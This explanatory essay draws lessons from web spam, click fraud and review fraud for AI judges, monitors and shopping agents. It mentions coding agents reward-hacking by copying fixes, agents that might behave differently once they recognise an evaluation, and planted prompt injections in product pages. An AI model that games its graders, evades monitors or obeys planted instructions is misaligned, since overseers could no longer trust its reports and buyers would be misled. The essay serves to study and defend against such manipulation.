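# Lessons from click fraud and ranking manipulation for AI agents fooling other AIs

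## What it means to manipulate an automated judge

Manipulating an automated judge means getting a favorable decision from a computer program without earning it. Programs decide which web pages appear first in a search, which ad clicks an advertiser pays for, how many stars a restaurant shows and which song a streaming service plays next. These decisions affect who makes money, and for about thirty years people have made a living by fooling the programs. AI models now do a growing share of this judging, and much of what they judge is the work of other AI models.

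An *automated judge* is any program whose score or verdict decides who gets money, visibility, approval or reward. It may be a simple counter or a large language model.

### Proxy signals and Goodhart's law

An automated judge rarely has access to what its owner cares about. A search company wants useful pages and an advertiser wants interested customers, but a program cannot measure usefulness or interest. Instead, it measures a *proxy signal*, which is something countable, such as a link or a click, that tends to accompany what the owner cares about.

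The trouble with proxy signals is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people start using it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats the law as a central obstacle to giving a machine the right goals. In the early days of web search, a page that used the word "mortgage" a dozen times was usually about mortgages, so counting words was a sensible way to rank pages. Then site owners learned that the count mattered, and it became much less useful as spammers generated millions of pages filled with repeated keywords (Castillo and Davison, *Adversarial Web Search*, 2011).

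*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four mechanisms behind the law, all of which fit the mortgage page. How often a page uses the word was only a rough guide to its relevance, so some top-scoring pages were bound to disappoint (regressional). A page that uses the word five hundred times is far outside the range where count and relevance were correlated (extremal). Adding the word to a page does not make it more relevant (causal). The page's owner may also be gaming the count (adversarial).

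Most of the history of online fraud falls in the adversarial category. AI models became capable of this kind of manipulation only later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimizes hard against a learned score. It set aside adversarial effects because the models of the time were too weak to produce them, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

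### Mistakes, optimization, manipulation and deception

A poor page may reach the top of a ranking because the judge made a mistake that nobody caused on purpose. For example, someone searches for "jaguar", meaning the animal, and the judge returns pages about the car. Better measurement will fix this kind of mistake.

Legitimate optimization raises a score by improving the thing being scored or by making its real qualities easier for a program to read, as when a shop rewrites its page so that a search engine can index it. *Manipulation* produces a proxy signal without the quality or event that the signal stands for. The border between the two is hard to draw. Alan Perkins, quoted by Castillo and Davison, proposed in 2001 that spam is any attempt to deceive a search engine's relevancy algorithm. His test excludes anything people would still do if search engines did not exist and anything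 a search engine has permitted in writing. Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues (2007), in *Link Analysis for Web Spam Detection*, thought an exact definition would mislead. In borderline cases, they compared the effort an author seemed to have spent on good content with the effort spent on scoring well.

Product quality is rightly not part of either test. Castillo and Davison stress that spam and low quality are separate properties, even though they often occur together. Their example of a high-quality source that spammed is BMW, whose German site Google temporarily removed from its index in 2006.

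*Deception* also involves a state of mind, because the deceiver tries to make someone accept as true what the deceiver believes to be false or misleading. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives an example in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). A drug company shows a dermatologist a sound-looking study of an acne treatment but withholds a larger, better one that found no significant benefit. The dermatologist then tells the public that the treatment is "clinically proven". The claim is deceptive and the company is liable for it, but the dermatologist is not, because he or she had no reason to doubt it.

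Manipulation does not require an intent to deceive. For example, a scoring program might learn to reward length because longer answers tend to be more informative and therefore better. A model that optimizes against the score will then write longer answers that are no better, without having any view about whom it is misleading. Perkins's word "deceive" works for human spammers, whose motives are seldom in doubt. It works less well for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a case in which coding agents copied the correct fix from a project's saved history. We can tell from the log of such a run that the agent manipulated the test, but we would need more evidence to tell whether it also meant to deceive anyone.

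### The restaurant that asks only its happiest customers

A restaurant owner could raise the restaurant's average online rating without improving the food by asking for reviews only at tables where everyone looks delighted. Each review would be sincere. If 60 of every 100 diners would give five stars and the other 40 would give two, the average would be 3.8 with everyone posting and 5.0 with only the delighted diners posting.

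The judging program made no mistake, since it correctly averaged the reviews it received. But what the owner did is hard to call legitimate optimization, because the average stands for what diners in general think, and the owner raised it without changing their opinions. It therefore counts as manipulation, even though no single review is false. The size of the distortion can vary. If 95 of every 100 diners would give five stars, the honest average is already 4.85 and the owner gains very little.

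The FTC reaches much the same answer in its endorsement guides. In one example, a marketer collects feedback from recent buyers and invites only the very pleased ones to post reviews. This may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise have been. Inviting every buyer would have been fine, even if the marketer said it hoped for praise. The FTC tells marketers not to ask only happy customers for reviews. Its staff explain that the agency's newer rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, does not specifically prohibit the practice, but that the practice could still violate the FTC Act.

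Google prohibits businesses on Maps from "selectively soliciting positive reviews", according to its complaint form, *Report business conduct*. PPC Land's *Google tightens Maps review policy* (2026) places the ban in the policy's section on rating manipulation. But the short definition in Google's *Rating Manipulation* refers to "fake and misleading content", and the happy diners wrote nothing fake. The definition covers the case only if "misleading" applies to the set of reviews as a whole.

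Perkins's test also works poorly here. Nobody would ask for online reviews if review sites did not exist, so his first exemption would not cover even a restaurant that asked every customer for one. The restaurant would be exempt only if the review site permitted such requests. Google allows merchants to request reviews of genuine experiences as long as they do not try to influence the rating.

Whether the owner is deceiving anyone depends on what the owner intends. An owner who just doesn't want to bother unhappy diners has manipulated the rating without deceiving anyone. But if the owner wants readers to take 5.0 for the general opinion and knows that it is not, the owner has deceived them using only true statements. The FTC asks about the effect on the reviews, so it doesn't have to prove what the owner intended. A rule for AI agents could also look at effects instead of intent.

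### When manipulation pays

Most manipulation is a business, and a simple condition describes when it is worth attempting:

p·G > c + (1−p)·L

Here p is the chance that the attempt passes the judge. G is the gain if it passes, such as a commission, a sale or a higher rank. The cost of trying, c, applies whether or not the attempt passes, and includes accounts, software, labor and whatever the same effort could have earned elsewhere. L is the loss if the judge or its owner catches the attempt, such as a closed account, withheld payment or a fine. The left side is the average gain per attempt, and the right side is the cost plus the average penalty.

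The reasoning follows Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, which assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Becker's p is the chance of conviction, so it runs in the opposite direction. The condition above is cruder than his model because it counts only averages and ignores attitudes to risk, but averages are a reasonable guide for someone who makes thousands of small attempts.

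Solved for p, the condition becomes p > (c + L)/(G + L). If the cost of trying (c) and the loss from getting caught (L) are both close to zero, so is the right side, and almost any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. Web spam worked this way. Castillo and Davison cite a 2005 estimate that a spammer could expect to earn a few dollars per sale from shopping affiliate programs and about six dollars per Viagra sale. Because each sale earned so little and so few visitors bought anything, a spammer needed millions of page views, which cheap automation supplied.

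The condition also explains why a defense can succeed without catching everything. Becchetti and colleagues endorse the view that a search engine only needs to detect enough spam to change the spammer's economics.

### Why a good check can flag mostly honest cases

Every check for manipulation also catches some innocent people. The number depends on the *base rate*, the share of cases that are fraudulent.

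Suppose a check catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest cases, and 1 case in 1,000 is fraudulent. Among 100,000 cases, the check flags 95 of the 100 frauds and 999 of the 99,900 honest cases. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged cases, about 9%, are fraudulent.

Catching more fraud barely helps, because even a check that caught every case would be right in only about 9% of its flags. Cutting the false flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to nearly half. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Citing studies of plant operators, Axelsson suggested that people stop trusting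 an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Researchers often test detectors for AI agents on data where attacks are common, which hides how many of the alerts would be false if attacks were rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for compromised or otherwise abnormal agents, including agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in text they read. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. The researchers calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector that had looked strong on a standard measure would be right in 7.6% of its alerts, or about twelve false alarms for each real one. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to read an agent's actions, would be right in 9.6% of its alerts when run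 on an open model.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting when agents fail at their tasks. In the test set, 87% of runs were failures, and 97% to 99% of flags were correct. If only 1% of runs failed, the expected share of correct flags would be 6%.

False alarms affect the profit condition. An owner who knows that nine flags in ten are wrong cannot punish everyone the check flags, so the owner has to pay for human review or set a stricter threshold for flagging. A stricter threshold lets more frauds pass, which raises p.

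### From search spam to AI judges

Search spam came first, in the mid-1990s, with pages full of repeated keywords. When search engines began to count links later in the decade, spammers built link farms, groups of pages that exist to link to one another. Ad fraud spread with pay-per-click advertising from around 2000. People or programs click on ads with no interest in the product, to collect a share of the fee or to drain a rival's budget. Review fraud spread with online shops in the early 2000s, as sellers bought praise for themselves and complaints about competitors. In 2025, Google blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews that broke its Maps policies and published just over a billion, according to PPC Land. Researchers were describing fake ratings aimed at recommendation programs by the early 2000s. Recommender gaming became a larger business in the 2010s, when streaming services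 paid royalties per play and fraudsters could collect them by using fake listeners.

AI models now serve as similar judges, often of content that another AI wrote. AI search tools choose which pages to read and cite, and language models wrote many of those pages. Shopping agents compare products using listings that a seller's AI may have written.

A *grader model* is an AI model that scores the output of another. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers language models that return a score, a label, a ranking or a preference between answers. The score can serve as a reward for training the evaluated model, so that model can learn to repeat behavior the grader scored wrongly.

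An *overseer* is any person or program that checks an AI agent's work or conduct, and a *monitor* is an overseer that watches while the agent acts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, uses two error rates. The miss rate is the share of misbehavior that the monitor lets through. For an agent that misbehaves, this is p in the profit condition. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable behavior that the monitor flags, the same quantity as the 1% in the fraud example. If misbehavior is rare, a monitor with a low miss rate can therefore still overwhelm its human supervisors with false alarms.

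## How search spam fooled ranking programs

Each time search engineers changed how their ranking worked, spammers found out what the new method rewarded and produced more of it.

### Keyword stuffing

Early search engines relied on word counts, which page owners could inflate with almost no effort because they controlled every word on their pages. They did this by *keyword stuffing*, which means adding words to a page, often in prominent places such as the title, so that it matches more searches.

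Spammers could raise a page's ranking with words that were irrelevant to it and invisible to visitors. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of keywords in a color that makes them invisible, so that people searching for something else end up there. Some search engines also gave extra weight to words in a site's address, so spammers registered thousands of addresses that spelled out the names of camera accessories, all leading to the same computer.

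Brin and Page reported in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that in November 1997, only one of the top four commercial search engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name. They attributed this mainly to the growth of the web, but also complained about companies that specialized in manipulating search engines for profit.

### PageRank

Brin and Page wanted a signal that a page's owner could not just write into the page. Their method, *PageRank*, became the basis of Google. It treats a link as an endorsement and gives more weight to endorsements from pages that have high scores themselves. A single link from Yahoo's home page could therefore count for more than hundreds from unknown pages. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) describes the score as a measure of human interest and attention, with links as the proxy.

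The score of a page is:

(1−c)/N + c × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of the linking page's score divided by its number of links)

N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor, c, is usually 0.85 and is unrelated to the cost c in the profit condition. A page with a score of 100/N that links to ten pages adds 8.5/N to each of their scores. Every score depends on other scores, so the computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

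Brin and Page explained the formula by imagining a bored web surfer. At each step the surfer follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the chance of finding the surfer there.

Because of the random jumps, every page scores at least 0.15/N, even if nothing links to it, so anyone who can create pages can gain score by adding more of them. But Gyöngyi and colleagues recall that people at first considered PageRank highly resistant to spam, because small local changes to links barely affect it.

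### Link farms and alliances

Spammers instead made large changes by building link farms, in which all the other pages exist to raise the score of one target page. A link farm is an early example of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many different ones.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best possible farm. Every supporting page links to the target and to nothing else, and the target links back only to supporting pages. If there are k supporting pages and no links from outside, the target scores:

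(ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target's score is 851/(1.85N), or about 460/N. A page with no inbound links scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 3,000.

Most of the target's 460/N score comes from links that pass score back and forth between the target and its 1,000 supporting pages. Each supporting page starts with 0.15/N and passes 85% of that to the target. Together with the target's own 0.15/N, this makes about 128/N. The target then passes score back to the supporting pages, which return it. Each round trip preserves 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the score, and adding all the round trips to the initial 128/N gives 460/N.

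Each additional supporting page adds about 0.46/N, so the thousandth page adds as much as the tenth. The only limit on a farm's size is the cost of running it, such as domain registration and hosting.

Two spammers can do better together. Suppose each has a farm like this one, and they change only the links on their target pages, so that each target links to the other and to nothing else. If the farms have k and m supporting pages, the first target scores:

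(ck + c²m) / ((1 + c)N) + 1/N

With 1,000 supporting pages each, both targets score 851/N. That is 85% more than either could reach alone, without either spammer adding any pages.

The extra score comes from the supporting pages. Each farm's total score is 1,001/N in both arrangements. When the farms work separately, the supporting pages hold 541/N of it, which is no use to the spammer because nobody needs to find those pages. In the alliance, the supporting pages hold only 150/N, the minimum for 1,000 pages, and the target has the rest.

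A spammer's gain depends on the size of the partner's farm. If a farm of 1,000 pages joins one of 100, the larger farm's target gains about 40/N and the smaller one's gains about 391/N. Larger groups can leave some members worse off. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated what would happen to ten farms with 1,000 to 10,000 supporting pages each. If every target linked to every other target, all ten gained. If the targets formed a ring, the largest farm lost score, so its owner would do better to leave, or to stay only if the others paid.

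These results concern the PageRank formula alone, and real search engines combined PageRank with other signals. But Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reported that spammers already used all of these structures widely. The same arithmetic would apply to a marketplace where AI agents rate one another, if each new agent's rating carried some weight before anyone had vouched for the agent. Two operators with a thousand agents each would then both gain by agreeing to endorse each other's main agent.

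### Cloaking

An inspector who opens a keyword-stuffed page or follows the links in a link farm can often detect the spam. *Cloaking* prevents this by sending a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, a different page from the one people see. A crawler usually identifies itself by name and connects from known network addresses. A cloaking site checks for these signs, then sends the crawler a page written to rank well and sends human visitors a page that sells something.

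Hidden text is a cruder way to do the same thing, since the program and the person receive the same file but only the program reads all of it. BMW's German site, which Google removed from its search results in 2006, had pages full of search terms and a script that immediately redirected human visitors.

Repeated visits can expose a cloaker only if the site sometimes mistakes the search engine for an ordinary visitor. If a site recognized 90% of the search engine's visits, each independently of the others, 20 visits would have an 88% chance of including at least one that it missed.

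The remedy is to make some checks look like ordinary use. A search engine can fetch a page once as its crawler and once disguised as a normal browser, then compare the two copies. This produces false alarms, because honest sites also change their headlines, rotate their ads and adapt pages to the visitor's country. It also fails if a site can recognize the disguised crawler.

The same problem affects any test that the tested party can recognize. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned on the full pollution controls. If an AI agent can tell an evaluation from real work, a perfect result shows its overseer only how the agent behaves during evaluations.

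### TrustRank

Link farms exploit the starting score that ranking programs give every page. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank, which gives that score only to a small set of *seed* pages that a person has checked. It relies on the observation that good pages rarely link to bad ones.

A program first looks for pages from which a reader could reach many others by following links. A person inspects these candidates and keeps the good ones as seeds. The program then divides the starting score among the seeds, gives every other page zero and runs the PageRank calculation as usual.

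Trust fades with distance from the seeds. Along a chain of pages with one link each, 85% of it remains after one step, 72% after two and 44% after five. A page also divides the trust it passes on among its links, so each link carries less when there are many. The reasoning is that people who add hundreds of links to a page probably check each one less carefully.

A link farm that can't be reached from any seed page scores zero, however many pages it has. Brin and Page had already written that restricting the random jumps to one page or a group of pages could make it "nearly impossible" to deliberately mislead the system.

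Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, which they grouped into 31 million sites. Many of the highest-scoring candidates for seed sites were spam sites that had copied the Open Directory, a large list of websites compiled by volunteers, and so linked to a very large number of sites. The researchers took the top 25,000 candidates and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They inspected the top 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had to belong to an identifiable institution or company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

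For the test, the researchers sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom group had 5 million. They inspected 50 sites from each group. Of those 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of the usable sites were spam.

Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups. Spammers may have reached the second group by building link farms. The group's 665 sites had an average score of at most about 2,300/N, and by the farm formula, a spammer working alone could match that with about 5,000 supporting sites.

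The researchers then sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes. The top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group dropped seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

TrustRank worked much less well further down its ranking. In the top ten TrustRank groups combined, 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups included only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no inbound links, and all of these except seeds scored zero regardless of quality. One of the inventors decided which sites counted as spam. The researchers acknowledged that this could bias the results, but they could not find an outside expert with enough time.

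Spammers could still get links from trusted sites by posting them on unmoderated message boards or by setting up a "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam. But finding a careless site or making something that people want to link to takes more effort than generating another thousand pages.

### Spam mass

A low TrustRank score does not show that a site is spam, since an obscure honest site scores low too. *Spam mass* estimates how much of a page's PageRank comes from spam, by calculating the score twice. The first score, R, is ordinary PageRank. For the second, R′, only pages on a list of known good ones get a starting score. The relative spam mass is the share of the score that disappears:

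(R − R′) / R

For the farm whose target scores 460/N, R′ is zero and the spam mass is 100% if no good page links to the target. If links planted on good sites add 40/N, R is 500/N, R′ is 40/N and the spam mass is 92%. Honest pages can also have a high spam mass if the list leaves out the part of the web that links to them, so the list has to be broad.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report testing the method on the same AltaVista index. It flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and about 95% of those were the targets of very large link farms. This is a strong result given how rare such sites were, since it implies roughly 1,250 false flags, or one for every 25,000 sites in the index. They do not report how many farms the method missed. The method fails on targets that get most of their score from links on other people's sites.

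Other detectors looked for link patterns typical of farms. Programs built many of the large farms and often gave thousands of pages exactly the same number of links. Pages with this pattern were nearly always spam. But skilled spammers built irregular farms, which lowered their scores slightly and made this check much less useful. Spam mass still worked on irregular farms because it depends on where a page's score comes from, and changing that requires real links from good sites.

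An agent can easily vary the wording and timing of its endorsements, but it is harder to fake a chain of endorsements that leads back to someone a person has checked. This is probably the most useful lesson here for overseeing AI agents that vouch for one another.

### Penalties and ranking changes

In the early 2000s, search companies employed specialists who looked for spam and removed it from the index. Gyöngyi and colleagues described this work as slow and expensive but critical to the quality of the results. Removal is a serious loss for a company like BMW, whose customers know it by one name, but it matters much less to a spammer who has hundreds of cheap domains and expects to lose most of them.

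Google later built more of its penalties into the ranking program. Its Penguin update, released in 2012, demoted sites for manipulative links. But site owners don't control who links to them, so a business could try to harm a competitor by pointing spam links at the competitor's site. Later that year Google gave owners a tool for disowning links. Since 2016, Penguin has mostly discounted spam links instead of demoting the whole site, which is safer when a rival may have planted the evidence. In the profit condition, demotion increases the loss from getting caught, while discounting removes the gain.

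Google keeps its ranking signals secret, so outsiders have to judge its defenses by their results. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) did this for searches where a high rank is worth money. The researchers repeatedly ran 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" on Google (through the Startpage service), Bing and DuckDuckGo from August 2022 to September 2023. They counted pages with affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission when a reader buys something.

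Affiliate pages made up 29% of Google's results, 42% of Bing's and 41% of DuckDuckGo's, but only 2.35% of a large sample of the web. Much of this gap is not due to spam, because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews often have affiliate links. A simple research search engine that ranks pages only by their text returned 18% affiliate pages. Spammers had no reason to target that engine, so 18% is a fairer baseline than 2.35%, although the engine searched a smaller collection of pages.

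The researchers also judged 9% of the sites that appeared most often on Google to be spam, compared with 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo.

Google made eleven substantial ranking changes during the study. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a change, and the most heavily monetized pages became less common. Affiliate pages then slowly became more common again until the next change. By the end, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, and Bing's, which had started out worse, had improved a great deal. The text of the results became more repetitive on all three search engines, which may mean that its quality fell. The study covers one year and one lucrative type of query, so it cannot settle whether search in general got worse, but it does show that the defenses worked and needed constant renewal.

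Most of the review spam sites that Bevendorff and colleagues identified were defunct by the end of the study. Some had begun as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced spam. Others seemed to be established sites that had been bought or hijacked. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites, which suggested to the researchers that adding a low-quality review section to a respected publication was profitable. Fortune (2024) described "SEO parasites" (SEO is search engine optimization) that live off legitimate web pages. Each of these methods exploits a reputation that a site has already earned, and TrustRank is vulnerable to the same tactic. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), spam aimed at AI answers also often exploits publishing platforms that the AI systems already trust.

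Language models have since made it much cheaper to fill a site with readable text. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) estimated that the share of websites consisting mostly of machine-written prose rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in early 2026, based on samples from a public web archive. They also ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing in 2025, and about two-thirds returned at least one such site in the top 20 results. The true figures are probably higher, because the free detectors they used miss text from the newest models. Machine-written text is not necessarily spam, and some of these sites may be useful. But they sell things more often than other sites, do less to bring visitors back, and often share an owner.

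Google released at least four spam updates in 2026. The March update took 19.5 hours to roll out, and the September one took nearly 14 days (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*). Reports suggest that the August update mainly targeted mass-produced AI text (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). Schwartz (2026), in *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, warned of collateral damage to honest sites. Szymanski (2026), in *Caught by Google's spam update?*, cautioned owners of affected sites that rushed fixes can make recovery harder.

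## Text written to sway language models that rank and buy

An AI search engine or shopping agent answers a request in two steps. First, a retrieval program selects a few web pages or product listings. Then a language model reads them and writes an answer, ranks the products or buys one. Keyword stuffing and link farms may still get a page through the first step. In the second step, the model bases its decision on the text it reads, much of which sellers wrote.

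PageRank could ignore a page's claims about itself, but a model comparing vacuum cleaners has to use them, because the manufacturer's page may be the only source for the weight or the battery life. Editing pages so that such models favor them is usually called *generative engine optimization*, or GEO.

### The BBC's hot dog test

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, showed in early 2026 that swaying language models can take little effort. According to eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026), he spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put him first and cited a contest he had made up. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot in the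 test that did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

Germain described a second planted page, about traffic police who hula-hoop, in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. When the interviewer searched for the topic during the conversation, Google's AI Overview named the officers Germain had invented. A Business Insider reporter later tried to take the hot dog title with her own article, and failed. Germain attributed this to the several pages that already repeated his version by then, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false.

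This test was easy because hardly anyone else had written about journalists eating hot dogs, so the models had no genuine page to compare with the fake one. A company that wants its accounting software named the best has to compete with many other pages. But Germain also found answers about a medical product and personal finance that drew on companies' promotional material. He cited a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and in about 44% of cases it relied on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

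### Which edits count as manipulation

Sellers can legitimately optimize a page by moving a product's battery life to the top, but inventing a battery life or an award is manipulation. Hidden instructions that tell the model to pick the product are also manipulation, because they would work just as well for any other product. They are a form of *prompt injection*, which means planting text that a model may treat as a command instead of as material to read.

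Persuasive writing is harder to classify. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats adding quotations, citations or statistics to a product description as "white-hat" rewriting. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) groups the same edits with keyword stuffing, as methods that fabricate or inflate. Which label fits depends on where the additions come from. A real test result informs the buyer, but a language model told to add statistics to a description that has none will probably make them up.

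*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewrite as an attack if it is meant to promote a product that is worse than the best alternative or fails one of the user's requirements. This covers a software company's page that doesn't mention that a feature comes only with the most expensive plan. Every sentence on the page may be true, just as every review may be true when a restaurant asks only its happiest customers to write one.

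On May 15, 2026, Google reworded its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Gizmodo, the sentence had not mentioned AI before. PPC Land reports that the update extended existing rules to AI answers and added no new ones, and Google told the press that it had already been enforcing them. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) describes the change as a response to the BBC's findings. Google's ban on hidden text covers most hidden instructions, and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. The rules are much less clear about visible, persuasive text, and they do not apply to other companies' chatbots and shopping agents.

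### How far text can move a ranking

Yu and colleagues tested persuasive text on 480 product searches and 96 informational ones, nearly all with ten candidates. For each search, they took the last candidate and had a program write two additions to its text, one that gave reasoning for a recommendation and one written like a customer review. The program revised each addition until the item ranked first or five rounds had passed. Of the 1,152 resulting texts, 57% put their item in the top three. Without the additions, the item would have ranked that high in 17% of searches. The fake reviews succeeded more often than the reasoning, at 67% against 47%. One fake review moved a car hose from tenth place to first by describing the reviewer's disappointment with rival hoses.

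The 17% is an average of two very different figures. Before the attack, the chosen web page was already in the top three in 64% of informational searches, but the chosen product was there in only 7% of product searches. The attack moved about 46% of the product texts from outside the top three into it. The same model, a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks and did the ranking, and a newer ranker might behave differently.

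SafeGEO used newer models and tested whether a seller can get a model to recommend something the user should not buy. Wen and colleagues wrote 600 shopping requests with firm requirements, covering products such as baby monitors and office chairs. For each request, they chose three products that were not the best match. They replaced one source about one of these products with a misleading version and left the other sources truthful. As a control, they tried a rewrite in the same format that made only supported claims and still mentioned the product's main drawback.

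The table compares the truthful rewrite with the average of eight realistic misleading ones, such as a buyer's guide that looks independent.

| Model | Flawed product in top three: truthful | Misleading | Top pick breaks a requirement: truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
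| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

The truthful rewrites barely changed the rankings. For Gemma, they raised the flawed product's share of top-three places from 3.2% to 3.4%, so the format and length of the text cannot explain the effect of the misleading versions. When a misleading source changed the evidence that Gemma cited, Gemma missed the product's flaw 54% of the time, compared with 7% otherwise. Even when Gemma detected the flaw, the product still reached the top three 59% of the time. The language model GPT-5.5 both wrote the misleading sources and labeled which products met the requirements, though people checked 60 cases.

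GEO-BENCH found much smaller effects. Nimase and colleagues tried 15 methods on 729 items, mostly products, and scored each item's rise on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a move from last place to first). In the most effective method, an attacker model repeatedly tested drafts on the ranking system and kept the ones that worked. This method scored 0.18 on Llama 3.1 8B, the small 2024 model used as the main ranker, which is a little over one and a half places in a list of ten. The same attacker model scored only 0.05 when it wrote a single text without feedback. Attacks that used the ranker's internal weights scored 0.03 or less, because the researchers tested them with a different ranking prompt from the one the attackers had prepared for.

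These studies are hard to compare directly. One set of attack texts scored 0.25 under its developers' evaluation program but 0.05 when Nimase and colleagues rescored it with their own. Across all three studies, though, rewording a description once, without feedback, did little. In Yu and colleagues' tests, products reached the top three 7% to 9% of the time after such a rewrite, compared with 7% without one. Large effects came when attackers could test their text on a ranker or made false claims about exactly what the user had asked for.

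### Agents that spend money

Microsoft researchers have studied the same problem with agents that complete a purchase. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, and other AI agents respond on behalf of the businesses. Some businesses put fake credentials, invented popularity or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others inserted instructions for the customer's agent.

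Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, although the more forceful instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that had planted instructions. Fake credentials and false claims of popularity also worked on the two small models.

The better results are encouraging, but they concern fairly crude boasts. A customer in this market wanted particular dishes and amenities, which an agent could ask the restaurant about, and a fake award had no bearing on either. The misleading sources in SafeGEO, by contrast, were about the requirement itself, which is probably why they so often misled newer models.

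A business in the simulated market could also win without lying, by answering quickly. Every model favored the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. A seller could exploit this by spending on faster servers instead of better food.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied how an agent chooses from a page of eight products. They shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. Position mattered a great deal. When the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much.

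A fraudster could exploit the way the agents responded to labels and ratings. When an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised that to 20–43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8–9%. An extra tenth of a star in the average rating raised it from 10% to 15–20%, which gives anyone who can buy ratings a strong reason to do so.

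Allouah and colleagues also gave a seller's AI the competitors' market shares and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. The edits raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the edits had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

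The experiment does not show whether these gains are legitimate, because that depends on why the edits worked. A new description that mentioned a useful feature missing from the old one would help the buyer, but one that merely used phrases that make the model more likely to choose a product would increase the seller's sales without offering the buyer anything more.

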